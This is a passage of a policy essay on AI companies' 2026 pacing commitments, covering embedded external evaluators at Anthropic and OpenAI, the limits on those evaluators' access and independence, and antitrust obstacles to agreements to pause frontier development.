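Deadlines make failure easier to see, since anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company that misses one will lose only some of its reputation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as still "nonbinding" after the meeting. In Han and colleagues' terms, the six have made a promise that nobody has agreed to enforce.

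### What the evaluators can see

The promise of embedded evaluators has progressed the most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why embedding matters. Outside groups previously mainly tested finished models just before release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models, and testing the model alone can't reveal them. Apollo later became one of OpenAI's assessors, so it had an interest in the argument, but the timing of the break-in supports the argument.

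Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, access like that of employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also appointed the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

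METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows both the value and the limits of such access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. The acceleration was less clear from public models alone, because part of it showed up only in models that Anthropic had not released. This is the kind of hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh think rivals need to see. However, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

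Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the results had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. If she is right, the company's conditional promises about highly capable models already apply, although its promise to delay when ahead also requires clear evidence that no rival is close. The report doesn't show whether the September call for pacing failed, because most of the period it covers came before the essay.

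OpenAI's four evaluators, announced on 16 November, are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, they may see unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what they are studying, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But METR's work will be less extensive than the kind of assessment it proposed in October. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo may interview, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

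Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such evaluations had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

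In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's September promise. He notes that OpenAI connected them to the Accord and did not mention that promise. In his second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mowshowitz adds that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

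Evaluators' independence is another weak point. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though the article objects that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic.

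### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Antitrust law might prevent even companies that trusted each other completely from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering any justification. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing AI models could look very much like an agreement to restrict output.

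Safety may not be an acceptable defence. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the agreement. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it would owe three times the damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

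The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which, if a model fails a safety test, its developer and others stop similar work.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor that can order pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
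| The companies agree with one another to pause | High, because a court may treat the agreement as illegal per se |
| A law requires every developer to stop at a set threshold | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause credible also create the legal problem. A written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and consequences for cheating would all help a court establish that competitors had made a deal. Holland & Knight suggests that companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables, though this arrangement would not limit how fast any of them developed AI.

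Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a partial way around this. Each company watches the other and slows down as long as the other does, without signing an agreement. Embedded evaluators who publish their findings could make this possible, and each company can admit them without its rivals' consent. Companies would still need to be careful about publicly offering to slow down if others do, because a court might treat an offer and its acceptance as an agreement.

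Lawyers and executives have proposed several ways to address the antitrust problem. Amodei asked in a footnote for government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Holland & Knight find that existing laws, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection, so a full exemption would probably need new legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could explain when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop would be the cleanest solution, though he saw no sign of one coming soon. He opposes a general exemption because a few dominant companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

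### What the companies were willing to do alone

Companies called for restraint despite their fear of rivals, which had more influence on the kind of restraint they asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI each admitted evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry, and each had briefly paused some of its own work. When a step might have left a company behind the frontier for longer, the company made it conditional on others doing the same. Anthropic had stated this condition openly in June, before an accident gave it a need to repair the industry's reputation.

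The condition could be sincere or a convenient excuse. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that wants to slow down will still race if it expects its rival to, so it behaves the same way as a company that only wants to win. The antitrust problem makes the two even harder to tell apart, because it gives both a respectable reason for not reaching an agreement. If Congress or the antitrust agencies removed that obstacle, a sincere company should quickly start negotiating a limit.

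The American Conservative criticizes pacing as incumbent protection and expects it to create a cartel of established companies. A limit on everyone's speed would indeed tend to keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei prefers regulation of all American frontier developers, including those unwilling to cooperate. Such regulation would suit an incumbent, but a company that feared being overtaken while it was being careful would also ask for it.

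The limits on evaluators are more revealing, because the companies chose them. OpenAI reserved the right to withhold intellectual property from Apollo. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both have good reasons to keep such information from competitors. But a rival would want it when deciding whether it is safe to slow down, and a rival that can't get it has more reason to keep racing.
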